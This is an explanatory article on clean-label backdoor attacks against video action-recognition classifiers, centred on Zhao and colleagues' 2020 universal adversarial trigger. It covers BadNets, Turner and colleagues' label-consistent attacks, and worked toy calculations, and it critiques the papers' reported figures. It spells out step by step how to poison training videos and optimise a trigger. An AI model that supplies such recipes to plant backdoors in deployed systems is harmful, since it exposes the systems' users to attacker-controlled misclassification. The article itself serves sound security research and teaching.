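# Clean-label backdoor attacks on video recognition models, and how Fudan's attack research bears on its backdoor defenses

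## Backdoors, poisoned training data and video classifiers

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally until its input contains the trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, and then it gives the output the attacker wants. Early research dealt mostly with models that classify still images. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), at Fudan University in Shanghai and the University of Melbourne, presented what they believed to be the first backdoor attack on models that recognise human actions in video. They altered a small number of training videos, left every label correct, and used a trigger they had computed beforehand. Some of these researchers have since designed defenses against backdoors, and further attacks that get past those defenses.

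### Training a classifier, and corrupting it

A classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes; the class with the highest probability is its prediction. Training requires examples that carry labels, that is, the correct class for each. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs lie from the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the total loss small. Write $F_\theta$ for the classifier with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ for the $i$-th training input, $z_i$ for its label and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. Training then looks for

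$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x_i), z_i).$$

Any pattern that helps predict the labels lowers the sum, because the formula has no term for what an image shows. The pattern could be the outline of a stop sign or a yellow square that someone has stuck on the sign.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, turned this into an attack. They considered a user who lacks the computing power to train a network, outsources the training, and accepts the result if it reaches a certain accuracy on held-out examples. A malicious trainer therefore has to return a model that passes this check but misbehaves on inputs with the trigger. The user also fixes the architecture in advance, so the trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and has to encode the backdoor in the parameters.

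Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They picked training images at random and made copies with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. They gave each copy the label they wanted the trigger to produce, added the copies to the training set and retrained the network. They did this for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, for example training the network to read a 1 with the pixel as a 5. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. With the pixel present, the network failed to output the attacker's chosen digit for at most 0.09% of images.

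The better-known test used American traffic signs. Gu and colleagues pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto images of stop signs (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, depending on the run) and relabelled these images as speed-limit signs. The resulting models classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with the picture as speed-limit signs. To check that this worked outside the dataset, the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model returned "speed limit" with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

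The three backdoored models were about as accurate on unaltered signs as the clean model, averaging 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% against its 90.0%. But in the bomb version, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked class by class might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign models that became active only when the trigger was present. If every backdoor produced such neurons, a defender would know to look for them.

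### Terms for attacks and attackers

In the stop-sign experiment, the yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to predict whenever the trigger is present. Two numbers measure how well such an attack works, and the attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added.

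Zhao and colleagues define attack success rate using only test inputs from other classes. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives a formula that covers all test inputs, including those that already belong to the target class. Including them hardly changes the result with 101 classes, but with ten classes of equal size, a model that has no backdoor and makes no mistakes would score 10%.

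A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. The BadNets attacker runs the whole training process and may even set parameters by hand. Gu and colleagues adjusted training settings in some of their digit experiments to make the attack converge. The attacker in the 2020 video paper is weaker, with no control over the training process. This attacker can slip a small number of altered videos into the training set, has access to the training data and knows which architecture the victim will use, but knows nothing else about how the victim trains. That is still enough to train a private copy of the victim's model and prepare the attack on it, as Zhao and colleagues do.

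Backdoor attacks also differ in whether they change labels. BadNets is a poison-label, or dirty-label, attack. It adds the trigger to training examples and changes their labels to the target class. The training set then contains stop signs labeled "speed limit", which a person or a simple filter can find. A clean-label attack alters training examples but keeps their correct labels. Zhao and colleagues started from a clean-label attack that Turner, Tsipras and Madry had developed for images. In most of the Zhao experiments, the target class is applying eye makeup. The attacker takes videos of people applying eye makeup, adds the trigger to the corner of the picture, and returns them with their original label. Somebody who checks labels against content will find no error, though somebody who watches the clip closely may still notice an odd square in the corner.

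### Video models and their data

A video classifier labels a sequence of frames, as an image classifier labels a single image. Classifying each frame separately and pooling the results would lose the order of events, so a door opening would look the same as a door closing. The example comes from *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017), which compared the main approaches to modeling time and proposed one of the two that Zhao and colleagues later attacked.

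Carreira and Zisserman's model is the Inflated 3D ConvNet, or I3D. An ordinary convolutional network slides small square filters across an image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge. They took a successful image network and gave every filter a third dimension, so that a square of $N \times N$ values became a cube of $N \times N \times N$ that extends through successive frames. These filters can respond to local movement as well as local shape. To keep what the image network had already learned, they repeated each flat filter $N$ times along the time axis and divided its values by $N$. A "boring" video, one image repeated, therefore produces the same response as the single image did in the original network. They trained I3D on snippets of 64 frames, about two and a half seconds of footage.

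The other model in the 2020 study, CNN+LSTM, processes space and time separately. A convolutional network (the CNN) turns each frame into a list of features, and a recurrent network (the LSTM), which carries a memory from one step to the next, processes these lists in order. Zhao and colleagues used a CNN that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs, kept it fixed, and trained only the LSTM, with one frame in every five as input. The poisoned videos could therefore change how the model processed the sequence of frames, but not the features it extracted from each frame.

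A two-stream network combines two networks and averages their predictions. One takes the ordinary colour frames (the RGB stream), and the other takes optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves horizontally and vertically between frames. Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiments on RGB models and tested a two-stream version separately.

Both datasets are small for the field. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) describes a set of 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 human actions, from applying lipstick to playing with a yo-yo. The clips average 7.21 seconds and measure 320 by 240 pixels. HMDB-51 holds 6,766 clips of 51 actions from films and the web. *Pooling the Convolutional Layers in Deep ConvNets for Action Recognition* (2015) gives its standard split as 70 training clips and 30 test clips per class. Carreira and Zisserman point out that its makers designed it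 to be hard, with clips of different actions in the same scene. Kinetics, on which they first trained I3D, has 240,000 training videos in 400 classes. Zhao and colleagues likewise started from an I3D model trained on Kinetics, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on each of the smaller datasets.

The table gives the models' clean accuracy before any poisoning, along with Carreira and Zisserman's result for an RGB I3D model pretrained on Kinetics.

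| Model | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, Zhao and colleagues | 91.5% | 63.4% |
| CNN+LSTM, Zhao and colleagues | 76.6% | 45.3% |
| I3D, Carreira and Zisserman | 95.1% | 74.3% |

The I3D models in the attack study were thus less accurate than the architecture allows, by 3.6 points on UCF-101 and almost 11 on HMDB-51. Some of the gap may come from differences in testing, since Carreira and Zisserman averaged over three splits of the data and over the whole length of each video. Still, any attack success rate on HMDB-51 was measured on a model that misclassifies more than a third of ordinary videos.

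### Two ways to count the poison

The poisoning rate is the share of training data that the attacker has altered, and it can be measured against the target class or the whole training set. In a typical UCF-101 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the target class has 101 training videos (coincidentally the same as the number of classes), of which 30 are poisoned. Zhao and colleagues call this share, about 30%, the poisoning percentage. But the model also trains on the other 100 classes, so the poisoned videos make up about 0.3% of all the training videos. In HMDB-51, which has half as many classes, poisoning 30% of the target class alters about 0.6% of the training set, or 21 of 3,570 videos.

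Much of the literature uses the second denominator, the size of the entire training set. Abbasi and colleagues do, as do Li, He and colleagues (2024) in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, a later study that shares two authors with the video paper. On this scale, the video attack needs about a thirtieth as much poison as the 10% at which BadNets still worked on digits, although its reported "30%" of the target class looks three times as large. The amount is small partly because a clean-label attacker can use only videos that truly belong to the target class, so poisoning all of them would affect only about 1% of UCF-101 or 2% of HMDB-51.

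In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues report an ASR of 68.1% with 0.001% of the entire dataset poisoned. That percentage cannot be right, because UCF-101 has 13,320 clips, training and test together, and 0.001% of that is less than a seventh of one clip. Perhaps they meant the fraction 0.001, or 0.1%, which would be roughly ten videos in the target class. But that is hard to reconcile with their statement that the ASR exceeds 60% when between 20% and 70% of the class is poisoned and drops sharply outside that range. The 68.1% figure is therefore not reliable evidence of how little poisoned data the attack needs.

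### The people

The 2020 paper lists Shihao Zhao, Jingjing Chen and Yu-Gang Jiang at Fudan, and Xingjun Ma, Xiang Zheng and James Bailey at Melbourne. Ma and Jiang are its corresponding authors. Ma appears most often in the later work, with changing affiliations. Two 2021 papers list him at Deakin University in Geelong: *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues), which erases backdoors from a finished model, and *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues), which trains a clean model on poisoned data. Yige Li, then at Xidian University, is the first author of both, and neither lists anyone at Fudan.

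By 2023, when Li, Lyu and colleagues published *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Ma had joined Jiang at Fudan, and both were also affiliated with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Yige Li was still at Xidian. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* lists all three at Fudan, with co-authors at Bosch, Melbourne and Singapore Management University. Here, "the group" means the video paper's six authors and their later co-authors. They are a loose network of collaborators, and not every paper in this line of research is from Fudan.

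## Why correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant

Zhao and colleagues adapted a method for still images from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019). *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* explains why the labels matter so much, and calls an attack label-consistent if every poisoned training example appears correctly labelled to a human. The attacker may therefore alter target-class examples only if a person would still give them the same label.

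This definition doesn't limit how visible the trigger is or require the examples to pass a statistical filter. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the paper, Turner and colleagues accept that a filter may flag their images as unusual. They only want the label to look correct to a person who then checks a flagged image, such as "bird" on a picture of a bird.

### What correct labels buy the attacker

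Turner and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They poisoned 100 images using the BadNets method, which changes the labels, and then tested whether a defender could find them. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, used it to score the whole training set, and inspected the 300 images whose labels it rated least likely. These included more than 20 of the 100 poisoned images, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The filter missed most of the poisoned images, but 20 plainly wrong labels are enough to prompt a defender to investigate further.

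Turner and colleagues ran the same attack on target-class images only, so that every label was correct, and it hardly worked. Even when they poisoned 25% of the target class (1,250 images), the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. With changed labels, about 75 poisoned images had been enough.

### Why the model ignores the trigger

A poisoned picture of a bird still shows a bird, so the model can classify it from the wings and beak, as it does every other bird in the training set. Using the trigger as well would hardly reduce the loss.

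A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Take a model that decides only whether a video belongs to the target class. It computes a score $a$ from the content of the video, adds a weight $w$ if the trigger is present, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(a + wt), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Here $t$ is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, and $w$ starts at zero. For a video that carries the target label, the loss is $-\ln p$, and its gradient with respect to the trigger's weight is

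$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -(1-p)\,t.$$

Each training step thus raises $w$ in proportion to $1-p$. If the content alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the gradient has size 0.05. If the attacker blurs the content until that probability falls to 0.5, the gradient is 0.5, ten times as large. In a poison-label attack, the video comes from another class, so its content might give the target label a probability of only 0.05. The gradient is then 0.95, so one mislabelled video raises the trigger's weight as much as nineteen correctly labelled, unblurred ones.

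The calculation holds the content score fixed, but a real network learns content and trigger together, and the order in which it learns them matters. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which the most frequent features of a class leave too little gradient for learning the rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simple demonstration with points in a plane. Shifting the points slightly made two classes separable along the horizontal axis alone, and a small network then learned to use only that axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods did not change this.

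A clean-label trigger is at a disadvantage because it appears in only part of the target class, while the natural content appears in all of it and is often easy to learn. Zhao and colleagues' I3D models were also pretrained on Kinetics, so they could probably recognise much of what people do in videos before they were trained on any poisoned ones. That would make the trigger even less useful for predicting the label.

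The same difficulty arises with text. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) explains that the words of a correctly labelled message already fit the label, so the model is less likely to associate the label with the trigger.

### Making the poisoned images harder to classify

Turner and colleagues concluded that the attacker should slightly degrade the natural content before adding the trigger. They developed two ways to do this, one using a generative model and the other using adversarial noise.

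The generative model is a GAN (generative adversarial network), whose generator $G$ turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. Moving gradually from one code to another changes the image gradually, for instance from a frog into a horse. Given a target-class image $x_1$ and an image $x_2$ of another class, the attacker searches for the codes that best reproduce them,

$$z_i = \arg\min_z \|x_i - G(z)\|_2,$$

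and generates the image that lies a fraction $\tau$ of the way from the first code to the second:

$$x = G\big((1-\tau)z_1 + \tau z_2\big).$$

(The paper prints $\tau$ and $1-\tau$ the other way round, but its example images show the original animal at $\tau = 0$.) The attacker adds the trigger to this image and keeps the label of $x_1$. Turner and colleagues chose $\tau = 0.2$ because the images they inspected at that setting still matched their labels.

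Adversarial noise is a small change to an image, computed to make a trained classifier fail. Attackers normally apply it to the inputs of a finished model. Turner and colleagues applied it to training images, choosing

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta),$$

that is, the image within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original on which the classifier does worst. They searched for it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. The attacker has no access to the victim's training, so the noise has to come from a separate model, and the attack relies on the tendency of such noise to mislead other models too. Noise that an attacker adds before the trigger for this purpose is called an enhancing perturbation here. In the main experiments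 $\varepsilon$ was 300 in Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of about 5 per value.

With this noise, 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the target class, 0.15% of the training set) gave an attack success rate above 50% for half the classes. Poisoning did not visibly reduce clean accuracy unless it covered the entire target class. The model then relied completely on the trigger and misclassified every image of that class that lacked it.

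The GAN method also beat the plain clean-label attack, but adversarial noise worked better, especially when Turner and colleagues allowed larger changes. They suggest that interpolated images are blurry and contain little evidence for any class, so the model can fit them during training by learning only a weak link between trigger and label. At test time, however, the trigger has to override a sharp image of another class.

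In the logistic model, if a poisoned video's content is neutral ($a = 0$), a trigger weight of 2.94 raises the probability of the target label to 0.95. On a test video whose content alone gives the target label a probability of 0.05, the same trigger raises it only to 0.5. If noise had pushed the poisoned video's content down to 0.05 during training, the weight would have had to be 5.89 to reach 0.95, and the trigger would then raise the test video to 0.95 as well. Turner and colleagues found some support for their explanation when they added plain random noise to the images, since a little noise improved the attack and a lot ruined it.

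Their most direct evidence is the loss on 300 poisoned automobile images during training. The loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower, when the trigger was present, but it stayed high throughout on the same images without the trigger. The model was therefore classifying these automobiles largely by the pattern in the corner.

That pattern is a black-and-white square of 3 by 3 pixels, which a reviewer could spot even if the label is correct. Turner and colleagues made it fainter, so that it changed each pixel value by only 16. The attack still succeeded with 300 or more poisoned images. Whenever the faint pattern worked more than 20% of the time, using the full-strength pattern at test time raised the success rate to essentially 100%. Random flips and crops during training, a common way to vary the data, made a trigger in a single corner almost useless. When the trigger was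 copied into every corner, the flips and crops improved the attack, perhaps because they made the images harder to learn and the trigger more useful.

An attacker can also choose images that are already hard for a model to classify. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes how Gao and colleagues select them, for example by high loss or by how often a model forgets them during training. The model can then learn the label more easily from the trigger than from the rest of the image.

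### The four conditions

All of Turner and colleagues' experiments used small images in ten large classes. Zhao and colleagues argue that such attacks are likely to fail under four conditions: more input dimensions, as in video; high resolution; many classes with few examples each, which they call a sparse dataset; and correct labels. A clip of 64 frames at 224 by 224 pixels holds 3,136 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that the network's convolutional layers may filter out the trigger as irrelevant when the labels give the network no reason to learn it.

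To test this, they ran the attack on five datasets, each time poisoning 30% of the target class and using a trigger that covered 1% of the image. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. VOC2012-10 consists of ten randomly chosen classes from VOC2012, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, and UCF-10 consists of ten randomly chosen classes from UCF-101. The last two rows of the table follow from the sizes of the datasets and are not in their paper.

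| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | VOC2012-10 | UCF-10 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 78.2% | 43.7% | 25.2% | 47.2% | 1.1% |
| Sparse dataset | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| High resolution | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Video | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Model | ResNet50 | ResNet50 | ResNet50 | I3D | I3D |
| Training examples in target class | 5,000 | 500 | about 400 | about 100 | 101 |
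| Poisoned examples | 1,500 | 150 | about 120 | about 30 | 30 |

Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack on UCF-101 with ten different target classes, and its success rate never exceeded 3.8%. This is convincing evidence that at least this version of the attack fails on that dataset. The table is much weaker evidence that the failure has four separate causes.

The table does not test whether correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant, because every column is a clean-label attack. The evidence that they do is Turner and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, where the BadNets attack stopped working once they poisoned only images from the target class. The natural comparison would have been a run on UCF-101 with changed labels, and later researchers found that image attacks with changed labels succeed on video.

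The other three conditions vary, but other factors change with them. The step from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 multiplies the classes by ten and also cuts the number of poisoned images from 1,500 to 150. VOC2012-10 is meant to isolate high resolution, but its classes have only about 400 images each, and Zhao and colleagues call VOC2012 a sparse dataset later in the paper. The 25.2% could therefore come from the resolution, the shortage of examples, or photographs whose content is easier to learn than the trigger.

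UCF-10 is probably the most useful column, even though it also changes the model from ResNet50 to a pretrained I3D. The table lists it as low-resolution, so its frames were presumably 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than those in the main experiments. It has the fewest poisoned examples of the four columns before UCF-101, though the table still marks it as not sparse. About 30 poisoned videos gave a success rate of 47.2%, higher than 150 poisoned images gave on CIFAR-100, so neither video nor a small number of poisoned examples was enough to defeat the attack. The attack largely failed on UCF-101, which uses the same model and about the same number of poisoned videos, but has larger frames and ten times as many classes. The table has no column that changes only the frame size or only the number of classes.

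Success rates also vary a good deal when none of the three conditions changes. In a test reported in *HaS-Nets* (2020), Turner and colleagues' GAN attack, with 25% of the target class poisoned, reached 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, another set of small still images in ten large classes. This 32-point gap is about as wide as the one between CIFAR-10 and UCF-10. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, compared poisoning and backdoor attacks under the same conditions and found them highly sensitive to details of the test set-up.

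Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) provide some independent support for the claim about resolution. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, they ran Turner and colleagues' attack on Imagenette, which has ten classes of larger photographs and about 1,000 training images per class. They poisoned 5% of the whole training set, roughly half the target class, but the attack succeeded only 15.03% of the time. Imagenette is neither video nor sparse, so those factors don't explain the low success rate. However, the model was pretrained and then fine-tuned for a single pass through the data, which gave it little time to learn a trigger.

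Luo and colleagues also report that their adversarial noise fooled the classifier on 95.69% of images. The poisoned images were therefore hard to classify, as Turner and colleagues recommend, but the model still did not learn the trigger well. Zhao and colleagues saw an extreme case in a separate experiment on UCF-101, where a fixed square trigger had a 0.0% attack success rate, with or without an enhancing perturbation. Making the content harder to classify does not seem to be enough if the trigger is too hard to learn.

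Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *FFCBA* that triggers designed for attacks that use wrong labels usually have much weaker features than the natural content, so under correct labels the model learns the content instead. Stronger triggers can be made without heavy optimisation. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label attack on images whose trigger comes from a fixed formula, with no training. For Zhao and colleagues, optimising the trigger raised the success rate on UCF-101 from 1.1% to 82.2%, with the same trigger size and the same share of the target class poisoned.

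## How the universal adversarial trigger works

Zhao and colleagues first train a video classifier on clean data, as their threat model allows. They then fix its parameters and search for a small patch, the trigger, that makes the classifier assign videos of every other class to the target class. Next they take some videos from the target class, add faint noise to weaken the natural features, paste the trigger into the corner, and put the videos back in the training set under their correct labels. After the victim trains a model on that set, the attacker pastes the same trigger onto any video they want the model to misclassify.

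The trigger patch is called adversarial because the attacker computes it against a trained model, and universal because one pattern has to work on every video outside the target class.

### Computing the trigger

The attacker first decides where the trigger goes. A mask $m$ has the same dimensions as a video and holds a 1 wherever the trigger will sit and a 0 everywhere else. Zhao and colleagues use a square in the bottom right corner, usually 20 by 20 pixels in a frame of 224 by 224. If $x$ is a video and $t$ the trigger pattern, the patched video is

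$$\tilde{x} = (1-m) * x + m * t,$$

where $*$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. Inside the square, the trigger replaces the original picture completely. Outside it, nothing changes.

The clean-trained model $F$ turns a patched video into a list of probabilities $h = F(\tilde{x})$, one for each of the $l$ classes. Let $y$ be the label vector of the target class, with a 1 in that class's position and zeros elsewhere, and let $M$ be the number of training videos from all the other classes. The trigger is the pattern that solves

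$$\min_t \; -\frac{1}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y \cdot \log F(\tilde{x}_i).$$

The logarithm applies to each probability separately, and the dot product multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Because $y$ is zero everywhere except at the target class, only that class's probability counts. The loss for each video is therefore the negative logarithm of the target class's probability, divided by the number of classes. It is small when the model confidently gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the attacker minimises its sum over all $M$ videos. Ordinary training minimises the same kind of loss by adjusting the model's parameters, but the attacker keeps those fixed and adjusts a small piece of the data.

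The search runs as follows.

1. Fill the trigger area with random values.
2. Draw ten random videos from the non-target classes and paste the current trigger into each.
3. Run the clean model on these videos and add up the losses to get $L$.
4. Compute the gradient $\delta = \partial L / \partial t$. For every value in the trigger, it gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly.
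5. Move every value one fixed step against its gradient, $t \leftarrow t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\delta)$, and go back to step 2 with the altered trigger.

Zhao and colleagues repeat this 2,000 times, drawing 20,000 videos in total, with a step size $\alpha$ of 1, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 9,537 training videos in the first standard split of UCF-101. If the researchers used that split, they drew each of the roughly 9,400 videos outside the target class about twice on average. The study ran on a single consumer graphics card. The printed algorithm has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 255, though any implementation needs one to produce a valid video.

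The update in step 5 comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so a value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The paper justifies this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If no input value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the most effective change moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, so that every change raises the score. With $n$ input values and weights of average size $m$ (a number here, not the mask), the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, which can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small if there are many input values.

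### A worked example

The toy logistic model that illustrated the effect of correct labels can also make the update concrete, again with invented numbers. This time the trigger consists of four pixels $t_1, \dots, t_4$, and the model adds them, multiplied by fixed weights $w_k$, to the content score $a$:

$$p = \sigma\Big(a + \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k t_k\Big).$$

The batch holds two videos from other classes, with content scores of −3 and −2. All four pixels start at 100, and since the weights happen to sum to zero, the trigger has no effect yet. The model gives the target class a probability of 0.047 for the first video and 0.119 for the second. The gradient of the loss with respect to pixel $k$ is

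$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t_k} = -\big[(1-p_1)+(1-p_2)\big]\, w_k \approx -1.83\, w_k.$$

| Pixel | Weight | Start | Gradient | After 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 100 | −0.037 | 101 | 200 |
| 2 | −0.010 | 100 | 0.018 | 99 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 100 | −0.009 | 101 | 200 |
| 4 | −0.015 | 100 | 0.028 | 99 | 0 |

One step raises the score of both videos by 0.05, the sum of the absolute weights, and the probabilities rise only slightly, to 0.050 and 0.125. After 100 steps, the score of each video has risen by 5 and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.95. The model now assigns both videos to the target class, although its weights are unchanged.

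The toy model also shows why the trigger must be large enough. Suppose a third video has a content score of −8. The trigger can add at most 6.4 to that score, with the first and third pixels at 255 and the others at 0, which raises the target probability to only 0.16. A trigger with eight pixels, using each weight twice, would raise it to 0.99.

In a deep network, the gradient for a given pixel depends on the video and on the other pixels, so brightening a pixel might lower the loss on one video and raise it on another. The algorithm adds up the gradients from ten videos, adjusts each pixel in the direction that reduces their combined loss, and then updates the resulting trigger using the next ten, which may reverse some of the changes. The patterns that remain after 2,000 rounds tend to lower the loss on most videos.

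### An adversarial patch under another name

Up to this point, the procedure closely resembles an earlier attack on trained models. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a printable sticker to maximise the expected log-probability of a chosen class over many images. A standard image classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker beside the banana, the classifier labelled the image "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster as a control was much less effective. Brown and colleagues think that a network trained to give one label per picture learns to detect the most salient object, and that an optimised patch can be more salient than any real object.

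Their patch had to work at any position, size and angle, so they varied all three at random during the optimisation. Zhao and colleagues fix the position and size, which makes the optimisation easier. But cropping can remove a trigger confined to one corner, and Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Look, Listen, and Attack* that video models are usually tested on several crops of each clip.

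The larger difference is in how the patterns are used. Brown's patch attacks a model that is already trained, while Zhao and colleagues also put their pattern into the training data of a model that has yet to be trained. They argue that the pattern carries information that fits what a model has already learned about the target class, and that this makes a backdoor practical on video. This is plausible because a fixed black-and-white square has no link to any class when training starts, whereas a pattern that a similar network already classifies as eye makeup is easier to learn as a sign of that class, provided that it carries over to the victim's model. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that different models often misclassify the same adversarial example, even when they differ in architecture or training data. The victim in the video study has the same architecture as the attacker's private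 model and nearly the same data, so conditions for carrying over are about as favourable as they can be.

### Does the pattern change from frame to frame?

Sources disagree on whether the trigger changes from frame to frame. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) groups it with attacks that put an identical trigger into every frame. But an illustration in the 2020 paper shows the trigger for eye makeup on four different frames of a video, which would be odd if all four triggers were the same. Nothing in the formula requires $t$ to be the same in every frame, either. If the trigger does vary, a 20-by-20 trigger for a 64-frame colour clip has 76,800 adjustable values, compared with 1,200 if every frame uses the same square.

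Zhao and colleagues don't say how a trigger that varies between frames would work when the victim samples only some of them. Soomro and colleagues give UCF-101 a frame rate of 25 per second, so its average clip has about 180 frames, of which the I3D model takes 64. The attacker has to know which frames the victim will sample, or spread the pattern over the whole clip so that it works with any selection. An attacker who alters clips after sampling avoids this problem, but needs much more access than one who only adds altered videos to a collection.

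### Two ways to weaken the original video

The enhancing perturbation comes before the trigger. For a randomly chosen share of the target class, the attacker looks for noise $\eta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty < \varepsilon} L(x+\eta).$$

The norm $\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. With $\varepsilon = 16$, each colour value in the video changes by less than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Zhao and colleagues solve the problem by projected gradient descent, as Turner and colleagues did for images, and again use the model trained on clean data. They then paste the trigger over the corner of the perturbed video. They tried two versions that differ only in the loss $L$.

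The uniform perturbation drives the model towards having no opinion. Its loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \hat{y}_j \log h_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \Big[\tfrac{1}{l}, \dots, \tfrac{1}{l}\Big],$$

which is largest when all classes have the same probability. On UCF-101, perfect success would leave each of the 101 classes, including the correct one, with a probability of about 1%.

The other version uses the loss

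$$L = -\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} y_j \log h_j,$$

where $y$ is again the target class, which is the correct class of the video. Maximising it makes the correct label as improbable as possible. Zhao and colleagues call this a targeted perturbation, but the equation describes what the literature on adversarial examples calls an untargeted one. A targeted perturbation steers the model towards one particular wrong class. Luo and colleagues, for instance, push their poisoned images towards whichever class the clean model considers least likely. The 2020 equation only pushes the video away from its own class and leaves open where it ends up. It is the same objective that Turner and colleagues used. The word "targeted" may simply refer to the backdoor's target class, from which the videos come.

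The paper's overview of the attack is also confusing, because it describes the noise as minimising a loss and moving videos "towards the target class". Taken literally, that would make the poisoned videos easier to classify without the trigger, when the attack needs them to be harder. The equations fit the untargeted reading, as does the paper's later remark that such videos look strongly like another class to the model.

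An example with three classes, the first of which is correct, shows how much the two objectives differ. Both measures leave out the constant factor $1/l$, and the attacker wants a higher value for each.

| Model's output | Uniform objective (mean log-probability) | "Targeted" objective (loss on the correct label) |
|---|---|---|
| Original video: 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −2.03 | 0.11 |
| Undecided: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
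| Confidently wrong: 0.02, 0.95, 0.03 | −2.49 | 3.91 |

The confidently wrong output scores best on the "targeted" objective and worst on the uniform one, where even the untouched video scores better. Zhao and colleagues report that their "targeted" noise often makes the model predict another class with high confidence.

The trigger adds evidence for the target class to videos of other classes. The noise removes such evidence from videos that belong to the target class, so in a poisoned video of someone applying eye makeup, the content suggests no class or the wrong one, and only the trigger in the corner matches the label.

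Turner's explanation for why adversarial noise worked better than blurry GAN images would favour the "targeted" version, because the model has to learn the trigger more strongly when the content clearly points to the wrong class than when it is ambiguous.

### Which part does the work?

To separate the effects of the trigger and the noise, Zhao and colleagues trained I3D models with static, random and universal adversarial triggers, using each with no noise, with "targeted" noise and with uniform noise. The static trigger is the fixed pattern from their baseline, the transferred image attack. The random trigger has a different random pattern in each frame. Every trigger measured 20 by 20 pixels, and they poisoned 30% of the target class. The table gives attack success rates.

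| Dataset | Trigger | No noise | "Targeted" noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | Static | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UCF-101 | Random | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| UCF-101 | Universal | 61.1% | 82.2% | 76.9% |
| HMDB-51 | Static | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| HMDB-51 | Random | 0.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
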